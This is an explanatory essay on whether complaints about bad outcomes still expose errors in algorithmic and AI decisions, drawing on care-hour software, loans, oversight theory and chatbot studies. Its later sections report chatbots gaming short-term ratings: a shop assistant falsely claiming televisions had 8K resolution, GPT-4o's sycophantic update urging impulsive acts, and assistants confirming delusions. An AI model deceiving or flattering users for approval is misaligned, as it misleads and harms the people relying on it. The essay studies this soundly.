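# Do Complaints About Outcomes Still Catch AI Errors When People Cannot Judge the Reasoning?

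## How a complaint can reveal an error

Public agencies, banks and employers use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview. The software ranges from fixed scoring rules to machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past cases. The people it judges can rarely inspect it, but they can see the result. An outcome complaint is a report that a decision had a bad or wrong result, made without assessing the reasoning behind it. People disagree about whether such complaints still expose errors as AI systems become more capable and their reasoning becomes harder for outsiders to follow.

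Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help to get out of bed and to bathe. A state program paid for an aide to visit her at home, and a nurse had set her allowance at 56 hours a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor asked the usual questions, typed the answers into a computer and told her that she would now get 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. Neither of them seemed to understand where the new figure came from. It came from Resource Utilization Groups, a system older and much simpler than current AI. The Arkansas Department of Human Services describes it as an objective tool for allocating care hours. Dobbs could not dispute the method, but she could and did say that 32 hours were not enough.

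She objected to the amount, and to do that she needed to know her own daily life, which she knows better than the agency does. To challenge the reasoning, for example by arguing that the software ignored a diagnosis or gave one answer too much weight, she would have needed the algorithm and the skill to read it. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a fact sheet for people in the program, the algorithm ran to 16 pages, and the director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand it and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

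An outcome complaint also differs from a request for what machine-learning researchers call recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) explains that a person who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct, while a person who contests it maintains that it was wrong. Contestability here means the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have someone review and correct it. People in Dobbs's position often have only the bad result as grounds for a challenge.

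### From a bad result to a correction

A person has to notice that something may be wrong before she can complain. Dobbs could do so because she had her old hours to compare with the new ones. A person who gets 32 hours at her first assessment has no earlier figure and may assume that 32 is normal. People mostly notice adverse decisions, such as refusals, cuts or penalties. Someone who gets too many hours from the software has little reason to complain.

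The person then has to file a complaint. Around 100 people came to Legal Aid of Arkansas in one year, most of them with cuts of 20 to 60%. That figure leaves out everyone who had an equally bad result but did not come. In emails about a coding error that had lowered many people's hours, department officials at one point suggested that those who had not appealed had waived their right to fight the cut. In Australia, an algorithm has set funding levels for older people's home care since November 2025. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* described an appeals process that can be cumbersome and stressful for people who often do not know the reasoning behind their score.

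Someone must then sort the complaints, because a bad result is not always an error. "Thirty-two hours are too few" can mean that the software miscalculated the hours under the state's rules. It can also mean that the rules themselves allow too few hours. That is a complaint about policy, possibly a justified one, and recalculating the hours won't settle it. The Australian figures show how little a raw count reveals. Aged Care Guide, a trade site, reported 989 requests for review, against 170 in all of the 2024–25 financial year under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalized 606 of the 989 requests. It had affirmed 92 decisions, varied or set aside 132, and found that 102 requests had no legal standing, while 215 applicants had withdrawn. So the department changed its decision in 22% of the finalized requests, or in 59% of those where it either affirmed or changed one.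 Withdrawn requests account for much of the gap, and a withdrawal doesn't establish whether the decision was right.

The reviewer, the person or body that upholds or rejects a complaint, has to check the facts and needs something to check the result against. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the home-care system on October 26, 2026. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reported his view that many of the algorithm's outcomes were inappropriate. But according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), his investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, which is easier to establish from outside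 than whether a clinical result is wrong.

A reviewer who knows that a result is wrong may still not know why. In Arkansas, nobody could have identified the software's two faults from the new number of hours alone. The Markup (2020) reported that advocates discovered the vendor's mistake only during litigation. Their lawyer had asked Brant Fries, who heads the research group behind the algorithm, to work out one plaintiff's category from her assessment. After a recess, the state's lawyer admitted that the software was using the wrong calculation. The vendor had installed a version that left out diabetes. A separate coding fault concerned cerebral palsy, the condition Dobbs has, and produced wrong figures for hundreds of people. Most of those figures were too low.

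In a separate case in the state courts, the plaintiffs instead used the bad result to show harm. According to Justia's case summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, they alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43% on average and left them too few to meet their needs. They challenged the validity of the rule, particularly the way the department had adopted it. They won a temporary order against the cuts, which the state's supreme court upheld, without having to prove that anyone's hours were miscalculated.

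The last step, correction, can help one person or extend to the whole system. Arkansas restored the hours of the plaintiff whose category Fries had checked. Fries later estimated that the diabetes omission had hurt about 19% of all beneficiaries, but he denied that it was an error and called the choice between the two versions marginal. Finding a fault of that size from one person's file often requires pooling, which means analyzing many complaints together to find a pattern that no single complaint shows. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reported that the Australian Ombudsman criticized the department for making too little use of complaints to detect malfunctions. The same article describes a woman with a progressive neurological illness who faced a wait of ten to eleven months, and notes that her family's complaint is not a statistical assessment of the system.

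### Counting errors and complaints

Four quantities describe how well the complaint channel works. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Its error rate, the share of its decisions that are wrong, is 5%. Suppose 20 of the 50 people with a wrong decision complain. Coverage, the share of real errors that draw a complaint, is then 40%. Another 40 people complain about correct decisions. These background complaints need not be frivolous, because a correct refusal can hurt as much as a mistaken one, and the two may look the same to the applicant. Precision, the share of complaints that point to a real error, is therefore 20 out of 60, or one in three. A short formula derives precision from the other three quantities.

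Coverage limits how many errors complaints can reveal. The 30 errors in the example that drew no complaint never reach the reviewer, and later steps can lose more errors but cannot recover these. A clerk may reject a valid complaint on a technicality, or a reviewer may find nothing wrong because the fault lies in code that nobody on staff can read.

### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

All of these counts assume that it is clear what a wrong decision is, but it can be unclear, as in lending. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know in advance who will, so it estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from income, debts and credit history, and refuses everyone below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and an applicant's details support an estimate of 85%. The bank applies its rule correctly when it refuses, yet 85 out of every 100 such applicants would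 have repaid.

For each of those 85, the refusal is wrong in fact, because the applicant would have repaid. None of the 100 refusals is wrong on the evidence, because each matches what the information available at the time supported. Freiesleben and colleagues, who build a formal account of contestable decisions on this distinction, call the first kind of mistake normatively incorrect and the second epistemically incorrect. They judge the evidence by the applicant's true details. A refusal based on the court record of a stranger with the same name is therefore wrong on the evidence, even if the software ran perfectly and even if the applicant would have defaulted anyway.

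Bad outcomes are an uncertain guide to errors because a sound decision can also turn out badly. A bank may correctly judge the evidence when it lends to a young borrower with a high salary and few debts, who then loses her job and defaults. By choosing a threshold for approving loans, the bank accepted that some of them would fail, a risk that Freiesleben and colleagues, following the philosophy of science, call inductive risk. A more capable model can bring decisions closer to what the evidence supports, and richer data can improve the evidence itself, but neither lets the bank predict who will have an accident next year. Some sound decisions will therefore still turn out badly, and some of the people they hurt will complain.

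### The dispute

On one view, growing AI capability should matter little to people who complain about outcomes, because they never judged the reasoning and so lose nothing when it becomes harder to follow. Dobbs can tell that nobody has come to help her into bed, whether a nurse, a flowchart or a neural network set her hours of care. Dai, Raji and colleagues come close to this view in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025). They propose that anyone who deals with an AI system should be able to report a bad experience to a body that gathers the reports, looks for patterns and acts on them. Their opening example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained in public that the chatbot was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not foreseen the problem, and it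 withdrew the update about a week later.

Dai and colleagues write that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system, and that the complaints that spread on social media are the ones suited to going viral. Their ChatGPT example also favors the argument, because users could see the objectionable text themselves, while a refused borrower has only a letter.

The opposing view accepts that people will keep noticing bad results but doubts that this will be enough. When most decisions are correct, most complaints may well concern correct decisions, since people object to refusals whether or not the refusals are right. Sorting through these complaints is slow and discouraging. Checking the facts is also hard because it requires knowing the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under the other decision. A bank that turns an applicant down never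 learns whether she would have repaid, and she cannot show that she would have. Finding the cause of an error is difficult too, because a complainant who cannot say what went wrong gives the reviewer nowhere to start. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision maker who is true to its own principles should reverse a wrong decision if the person brings sufficient evidence, but a person who can point only to a bad result has very little evidence.

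Much of the disagreement is about which errors will remain as systems improve. The Arkansas tool, a flowchart-like algorithm that scored about 60 items, had crude faults. It suddenly cut hours for people whose condition had not changed, so they could compare their new allowance with the old one without knowing what a correct decision would have been. If better systems mainly eliminate faults like these, the errors that complaints catch most easily will disappear, but if they still occasionally make large, obvious errors, complaints will remain largely useful even when the reasoning is obscure.

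The claim that complaints become less effective at exposing errors can also mean two things. Complaints may expose a smaller share of the errors, such as 5 of every 50 where they once exposed 20. Or they may expose the same 40% but take more work to review, so that a reviewer who used to read three files to find one error now has to read twenty. Adding reviewers can make up for the extra work, but it doesn't help with errors that draw no complaint, and it helps little with errors that no reviewer would recognize. On a fixed budget, the extra work soon reduces the share of errors found too, because some files go unread.

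The cost is also far easier to observe because it appears in the reviewer's own records. An error that nobody complains about leaves no record, so an agency that wants to know what share of errors come to light has to check a sample of uncontested decisions. That share can fall even when fewer people are living with a mistake. A system that makes 50 errors, of which 20 (40%) come to light, leaves 30 undetected, while one that makes five, of which one (20%) comes to light, leaves four.

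## Judging results without judging reasons

Dobbs could object to 32 hours because she knew what her days were like. A driver who knows nothing about engines can likewise tell that the garage has not fixed her car. Yet a person who cannot follow a mechanic's reasoning seems badly placed to judge the mechanic. Socrates raises this puzzle in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

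### Checking an expert's record

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks the novice has some evidence, such as the two experts' financial interests and whether other experts agree with them. He suggests that the two experts' track records may be the best evidence.

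Goldman argues that a novice can use an expert's track record, even though scoring past answers seems to require knowledge she lacks. A claim can take expertise to assess at one time and none at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe will know on the day itself. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice who has learned no astronomy can infer that this person has some special way of knowing.

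Similarly, untrained people often cannot say what would fix an air conditioner, but they can watch someone make the repair and see the machine run again. Goldman adds that luck rarely explains such successes, because the questions have so many possible answers. For example, a doctor who finds the one medicine that helps, out of tens of thousands, probably did not guess.

People could see an eclipse just as easily if the astronomer's methods for predicting it became far more obscure. This is the strongest reason to expect complaints about outcomes to keep catching errors as AI grows.

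The argument needs some adjustment before it fits a complaint. Goldman's novice uses many results to decide whom to trust. A complainant usually has one result, which can support only the narrower conclusion that this decision was wrong. Goldman also thinks novices can use track records only some of the time. He points out that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. He hopes to extend the method to experts whom others with verified records have vouched for or trained.

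The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objects that in some fields it takes expertise to recognize success. He calls such a field a cognitive island when non-experts have no test of their own and the field has no link to another one that offers a test. Moral judgment is a plausible example. Someone with poor moral judgment who looks for a good adviser will tend to pick one who shares her mistakes, and the advice will then confirm them. *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts*, a Kuhnian analysis of expertise, argues that Goldman's whole list of criteria works well as a rule of thumb in fields with a "normal science" but becomes unusable in fields without one. Normal science is Thomas Kuhn's term for research within a framework that everyone in the field accepts.

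Nguyen's objection doesn't apply to eclipses and air conditioners, so its force depends on how many consequential decisions resemble them. A single profession can involve both kinds. A patient can tell whether a painkiller has worked, but not whether a blood pressure drug has, because she felt well before taking it and wouldn't notice that it had prevented a stroke.

### Fire alarms

Goldman's novice only has to make up her own mind. A complainant also has to persuade someone with the power to change the decision, and that person may understand the reasoning no better than the complainant does. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave political scientists their standard account of how this can work. It describes two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress itself looks for problems by reading documents, commissioning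 scientific studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this method as centralized, active, direct and costly. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies on its behalf.

*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains why the second method can be a sensible choice rather than a sign of neglect. The people affected gather the information, so Congress has to do little of that work itself. The prospect of an alarm may also deter an agency from misbehaving. Deterrence could work with AI too, though it would act on the agency that buys a scoring program rather than on the program itself. An agency that has to answer complaints might test the program more carefully.

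People who raise alarms have their own interests, and much of the later research studies the distortions this causes. Cameron and Gordon describe work by the economist Canice Prendergast on agencies that hand out benefits. Clients complain when an agency refuses them a benefit and stay quiet when it grants one, whether or not they deserved it, just as students complain only about grades that are unexpectedly low. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996) found that such one-sided information leads to one-sided control, which makes regulators' decisions biased and inconsistent. An overseer who hears only from people with too few care hours will push the system to grant more, and may never learn how many people have too many.

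Cameron and Gordon studied alarms in elections, where challengers and activists warn voters about an incumbent. They conclude that voters can learn a great deal from a challenger's alarm, provided they can verify it with almost no effort. When they cannot, the incumbent can call it fake and voters will often disregard it. Part of Dobbs's complaint was this easy to verify, since anyone could confirm the cut by comparing two figures, but confirming that the new figure was too low took a closer look at her life.

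### Four conditions

Goldman's examples show that outsiders can judge a result only if they can see it and it arrives soon enough. An eclipse predicted for 2130 is a good test of an astronomer, but people who heard the prediction as adults in 2000 will not live to see it. A complainant needs to see the result while an appeal is still open and a correction would still help her.

The result must also be traceable to the decision. Goldman's air conditioner meets this condition because the owner watches the repair and then watches the machine start. If it started again on its own an hour later, she couldn't credit anyone. People also need a known standard, meaning some idea of what a correct result would look like. Goldman mentions this in a parenthesis, where he writes that the treated system should recover "faster than untreated systems do". The owner can judge the repair by whether the air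 conditioner works, but recovery from a cold isn't enough to judge a treatment, because most people recover anyway.

Four kinds of decision meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Decision | Visible | Soon enough | Traceable | Known standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit cut after a mistaken identity match | Yes, if the notice names the record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut in care hours | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes for existing clients, weak for new ones |
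| Refused loan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long-run financial advice | In part | No | Hardly | In part |

Suppose a benefits office cuts a woman's payment because it has confused her with a namesake who has a well-paid job. If the office mentions the job in its notice, she can refute it without understanding the software, because she knows where she works. If the office tells her only that she no longer qualifies, she knows little except that she has lost money. The strength of her complaint therefore depends on whether the office discloses the fact it relied on. A more capable system that weighs hundreds of records at once may make errors harder to contest, because no single record explains the cut and the office may list none of them.

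Care hours are nearly a clear case of people judging results without judging reasons. A missed visit can be hard to trace to the number of hours allowed, because an understaffed provider may be at fault instead. The larger weakness is that only existing clients can compare their hours with an earlier figure set by a nurse. Once software has set everyone's hours for a few years, nobody will be able to make that comparison, even if the software is no harder to understand than before.

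A refused borrower has no standard for judging the decision because she cannot show that she would have repaid. Financial advice can be judged against a rough standard, but only after many years. A woman who follows a program's advice on her pension from the age of 35 can compare her savings at 65 with what a cheap fund that tracked the whole market would have earned. By then it is too late to do much about a shortfall. She will also have changed jobs, withdrawn money and ignored some of the advice, and any of these, or bad luck in the markets, could explain the gap. Only part of the result, such as the fees, is visible early on.

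### Ratings before and after the result

People often have to give an opinion before these results are in. Cameron and Gordon note that when voters can see an official's actions but the consequences are delayed or obscure, the official has an incentive to pander, which means doing what is popular now even when she knows it will not work. Chatbot training creates a similar pressure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people compare a model's answers, usually right after the conversation, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer.

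Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when the feedback comes later. They reason that a person who rates advice on the spot is really rating her own forecast of how it will turn out, and that the adviser can influence this forecast. Call the state of the world *s* and the person's state of mind after the conversation *z*, and let EU(*s*, *z*) be the benefit that she can expect from there on. A rating on the spot reflects her

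foresight value = the average of EU(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from her own belief b(*s* | *z*).

The belief b depends on *z*, and the chatbot has just shaped *z*. A chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making her too optimistic. Liang and colleagues propose to replace this with a

hindsight value = the average of EU(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from a prediction P(*s* | *w*),

where *w* is the internal state of a separate model of the world that has not seen the conversation. The person's choices still depend on what the chatbot told her, but the prediction of how those choices turn out does not. Even if this world model is inaccurate, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading her about the outcome.

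The researchers tested this in a simulated shop. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, for example, and chooses among three models. The chatbot can see a table of features and prices, but the customer has to ask. Her true benefit is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys an item that doesn't meet her requirement. If the item does meet it, her benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price she paid. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on feedback from a larger language model, which also played the customer and predicted the outcomes. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The one trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that none of them had it.

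The team then recruited 200 people through an online platform. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people dealt with one chatbot and ten with the other. Each person chose questions from a fixed set, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

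| Chatbot's training | Rating before the result | Rating after the result | True benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before customers learned the result, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these early ratings showed no significant correlation with how well the customer had done. Learning whether the television had 8K resolution was enough for customers to tell the honest chatbot from the dishonest one without understanding either chatbot's reasoning.

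The experiment also makes hindsight look easier than it usually is. The experimenters announced the result within minutes and described it in terms of a requirement they had assigned, so all four conditions held by design. People who decided not to buy received no further information. A customer whom a chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would never have found out, so her second rating could not have reflected the mistake.

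*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the AI developer Anthropic and academic groups, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. The researchers used a language model to classify the conversations instead of reading them individually. They looked for cases in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion or scripting messages to a partner word for word. The most common severe kind was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

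In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. This agrees with what Liang and colleagues found in the shop, since users gave their ratings before most of the consequences occurred. Sharma and colleagues caution that the higher ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others as well as a weakness of short-term ratings.

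Sometimes the consequences appeared later in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice in 0.018% of conversations. In one cluster of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once. They wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their intuition. These people could judge the result well because a reply or a blocked number came quickly and plainly followed from the message, and because they knew how they would normally have put things.

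In another cluster of about 50 cases, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories with the chatbot's encouragement and had acted on them, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some lost money or became isolated, and others ran into legal trouble. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. They didn't trace these bad results to the chatbot, and the belief it had confirmed gave them another explanation. Goldman's novice can judge an adviser by results because the adviser cannot alter what an eclipse looks like. An adviser who also shapes how a person interprets events can make this test unreliable. That influence probably matters more as chatbots become more persuasive, and greater capability can therefore weaken outcome complaints even if a system's reasoning is no harder to follow.

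Sharma and colleagues consider their figures a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the chat to mention it. The 50 cases in each cluster can't show how often people in general recognize bad advice, but they do show that some people harmed by it recognize it and others don't.

### The GPT-4o update

The most public case of users noticing a fault is the GPT-4o update that Dai and colleagues open with. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released it on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28, so the problem lasted days, not the week or so that Dai and colleagues counted. OpenAI writes that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

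In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It had wanted to make the model more intuitive and helpful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed, which he compared to a good engineering report on an outage.

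So users supplied both the kind of signal that OpenAI blamed for the fault and the complaints that ended it. This can happen because a user who is told that her business plan is brilliant may enjoy the praise and press thumbs-up, while someone who sees screenshots of the same praise for a dozen bad plans can tell that something is wrong. Dai and colleagues point out that a large number of posts about the same problem got OpenAI's attention.

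Flattery is an unusually easy fault to notice. Users saw the text at once and knew which system had written it. They could compare it with how ChatGPT had behaved the week before and with the common knowledge that a chatbot should not tell people to stop taking their medication. The change was also abrupt and reached a very large number of people at once. Some of the evidence came from users who had no grievance. Dai and colleagues describe users who deliberately provoked the model with odd prompts, including requests for monologues by unsavory fictional characters, and posted the results. That is closer to amateur testing than to an outcome complaint. A refused borrower cannot do the same, because she cannot resubmit her application a hundred times with small changes.

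The case shows that ordinary users can catch, within days, a fault that a leading developer missed. It is much weaker evidence that they can catch faults that appear slowly. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They could not say why, though a change in who gives feedback is one possible explanation. Seeing the trend took a systematic analysis of a year of conversations. Someone who uses a chatbot every day while it becomes slightly more agreeable each month has no old version to compare it with.

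### Supervising outcomes or supervising the process

When developers decide what to reward in training, they face a choice like the one between alarms and patrols. In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit research lab, argued for supervising the process. They wanted developers to build systems out of reasoning steps that people can understand, and to check those steps directly. Outcome supervision instead trains a system from end to end and rewards it for the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun worried mainly that many tasks where help would be valuable, such as long-range forecasting and policy, yield no outcomes to train on. They also worried that a capable system that learns to maximize a measure of outcomes may learn to game the measure.

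Liang and colleagues worry that outcomes may be missing because results come too late or because nobody has a standard to judge them against, as with pension advice. They also worry that a system can game its feedback by producing a sign of a good result that a supervisor can see, such as a satisfied customer, without the result itself. The shop chatbot did this under immediate feedback. They also cite theoretical work by Leon Lang and others, which suggests that an AI assistant could learn deception from the feedback of people who cannot fully observe what it does.

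Liang and colleagues also worry about gaming, and they respond by showing the evaluator a better outcome. A model can describe in seconds how a purchase would have worked out months later, so simulation makes the result visible without the wait. The evaluator still needs a clear standard and a plain connection between advice and result, both of which the shop provided. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture cause and effect in long, multi-stage processes. Their argument also implies another limit. When an independent model predicts the outcome, training does not reward a chatbot for lying about it, but if the prediction is wrong, training will teach the chatbot to give wrong advice without any deception.

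Judging the process avoids all four conditions, but it requires someone who can judge the steps. Fewer people can do this as a system's reasoning moves further beyond what its supervisors understand. This is Nguyen's problem again, since it takes an expert to recognize a good step. Here Goldman's argument favors judging outcomes, because an expert whose methods nobody else understands can still build up a record that everyone can check.

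Each side is right about some cases. Supervising outcomes works well for the shop and for care hours, because the people affected soon notice a bad result and can help with the supervision. With pension advice, reviewing the reasoning at the time is nearly the only check that could help before the client retires. She cannot do that herself, so an auditor or a regulator would have to review the advice without waiting for her to complain.

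## What a complaint is worth when most decisions are correct

People sometimes contest correct decisions even when they can see the result clearly. As a system makes fewer mistakes, these complaints take up a larger share of a reviewer's time.

### Precision and the error rate

Call the error rate *e*, the coverage *s* and the background complaint rate *f*, which is the share of correct decisions that draw a complaint. A fraction *e* of all decisions is wrong, and people complain about a fraction *s* of those, so justified complaints amount to *es*. The other 1 − *e* are correct, and people complain about a fraction *f* of them, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. Precision is the justified complaints divided by all complaints:

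precision = *es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

This formula applies Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, which here is a complaint. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, *e* was 5%, *s* was 40% and *f* was 40 out of 950, or 4.2%. The formula gives a precision of one in three, as before.

In a larger hypothetical example, a system issues 1,000,000 adverse decisions a year. Half of the people who receive a wrong decision complain, as do 5% of those who receive a correct one.

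| Error rate | Wrong decisions | Justified complaints | All complaints | Precision | Complaints read per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 95,000 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 54,500 | 9% | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | 50,450 | 1% | 101 |

Coverage is 50% in every row, so the complaints still point to half of all errors. But a reviewer has to read more files for each error she finds.

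The number of files to read falls from 95,000 to 50,450. An agency with enough staff to read every complaint about the worst system therefore has enough to read every complaint about the best one. It may not have enough if cheap software leads it to make ten times as many decisions, or if a finance director notices that 99 out of 100 complaints lead to no correction and cuts the staff who read them. Whether that cut is sensible depends on how much the agency values correcting one error.

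A rearranged version of the formula shows what a complaint still tells the reviewer:

odds that a complaint is justified = (*e* / (1 − *e*)) × (*s* / *f*)

The ratio *s*/*f* measures how many times more likely people are to contest a wrong decision than a correct one. In the example it is 10, whatever the error rate. When one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer finds an error in one of every 101 complaints, compared with one of every 1,000 files opened at random, so complaints are still about ten times as good a place to look.

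Hard-to-follow reasoning affects precision through the ratio *s*/*f*. If applicants can tell a mistaken refusal from a correct one, they contest the mistaken ones far more often. If they cannot, *s*/*f* falls toward 1, where a contested refusal is no more likely to be mistaken than one picked at random.

Precision would stay at 53% only if *f*, the share of people with correct decisions who complain, fell along with the error rate. That share would have to drop from 5% to 0.45% when the error rate reaches 1%, and to 0.045%, about a hundredth of its original level, when the error rate reaches 0.1%.

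### Rising standards

Evidence from chatbots suggests that people don't simply become easier to please as systems improve. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until after the vote. Many of the models were fixed versions, so any change in verdicts on the same two fixed models must come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

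The researchers analyzed 1,260,967 votes on such pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs drew at least fifty votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Meanwhile the models on the site improved a lot. By the researchers' ratings, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often, in 19.4% of all contests in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

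Chen and colleagues looked for explanations other than pickier voters. After they adjusted for the language, difficulty and length of the prompts, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. It was 1.41 points for dated model versions that OpenAI and Anthropic say do not change. Changes to the site's design did not explain the rise either. Voters whom the researchers tracked by network address became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start.

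In the researchers' model, a voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below the quality she will accept. She may reject more answers because she has raised that bar, or because she reads more closely and notices more flaws. Chen and colleagues cannot tell which is happening. The difference matters to a complaints office because closer reading helps people spot real errors, so it can raise coverage as well as background complaints, while a higher bar mostly adds complaints about decisions that would once have satisfied people. Some of those complaints may still be fair, since the researchers point out that users' needs may have risen.

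A vote on Chatbot Arena is also quite different from an appeal. It takes one click, and the voters chose to compare AI models and hadn't lost a benefit. Voters and applicants may also judge by different standards. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge an unchanged product against the rest of its category, so ratings should fall fastest where products improve fastest. Someone who uses several chatbots can make that comparison, while an applicant for disability benefits usually deals with one agency and judges the result by what she needs. The votes end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards kept rising after that. Still, they give little reason to expect a hundredfold fall in background complaints.

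The researchers also measured the drift. They estimated each month's change in harshness from other models' pairs, and subtracting it reduced the average rise for a given model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An agency could do something similar by showing the same old cases to new groups of people every year and asking whether they would contest the result. If the share saying yes rose, the agency would know that some of its new complaints reflect changed standards rather than worse decisions.

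### Complaints from people who want a yes

Canice Prendergast, the economist who studied why clients complain about refusals and stay quiet about approvals, gives a different reason to expect background complaints to persist. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), he argues that governments tend to use bureaucracies precisely where they cannot trust consumers to choose efficiently. A restaurant wants satisfied diners, so its owner can learn from a complaint about a bad meal, but a benefits office does not aim to satisfy every applicant. Applicants want the benefit whether or not they qualify, and they want it no less when the office becomes more accurate.

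One-sided complaints also affect how officials behave. Suppose a caseworker is unsure whether an applicant qualifies. If she wrongly refuses, the applicant complains, and an investigation may damage her career. If she wrongly approves, nobody complains. Approving is therefore safer for her, especially if the agency pursues complaints vigorously.

Prendergast shows that when this temptation is strong enough, an agency can do better by ignoring some legitimate complaints. It leaves some mistakes uncorrected so that its staff will be willing to refuse people who don't qualify. His model also predicts that the agency will delay decisions too long and bias its oversight against consumers. According to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, an account of his work for general readers, he recommends that agencies look more closely where complaints are noticeably lacking.

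Prendergast's example is the Los Angeles police. After a scandal in an anti-gang squad, the department made complaining easier and began to investigate every complaint, instead of 50 to 70% of them. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999. The department fired 55 officers for wrongdoing in 1998, compared with an average of 13 a year before. Between 1998 and 2001, narcotics arrests fell by half. Prendergast describes officers who would "drive and wave", passing through poor neighborhoods without stopping to confront suspects. Gang violence rose in the same years. Figures from one city before and after a change can't rule out other causes, but his model does predict a fall in arrests.

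Prendergast (2016) claims in *Bureaucratic Responses* that because many public services have no price, agencies ignore the most credible complaints and demand the most red tape from clients who already know what they need. Tammy Dobbs, who knew exactly how much help she needed at home, was such a client.

The people who set the threshold for scoring software may choose one that approves doubtful claims to avoid trouble, because they answer for the complaints. The software has no such motive, but an agency that retrains it on successful appeals could produce the same effect unintentionally, since those appeals contain wrongful refusals and almost no wrongful approvals.

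### Reading a hundred files to find one error

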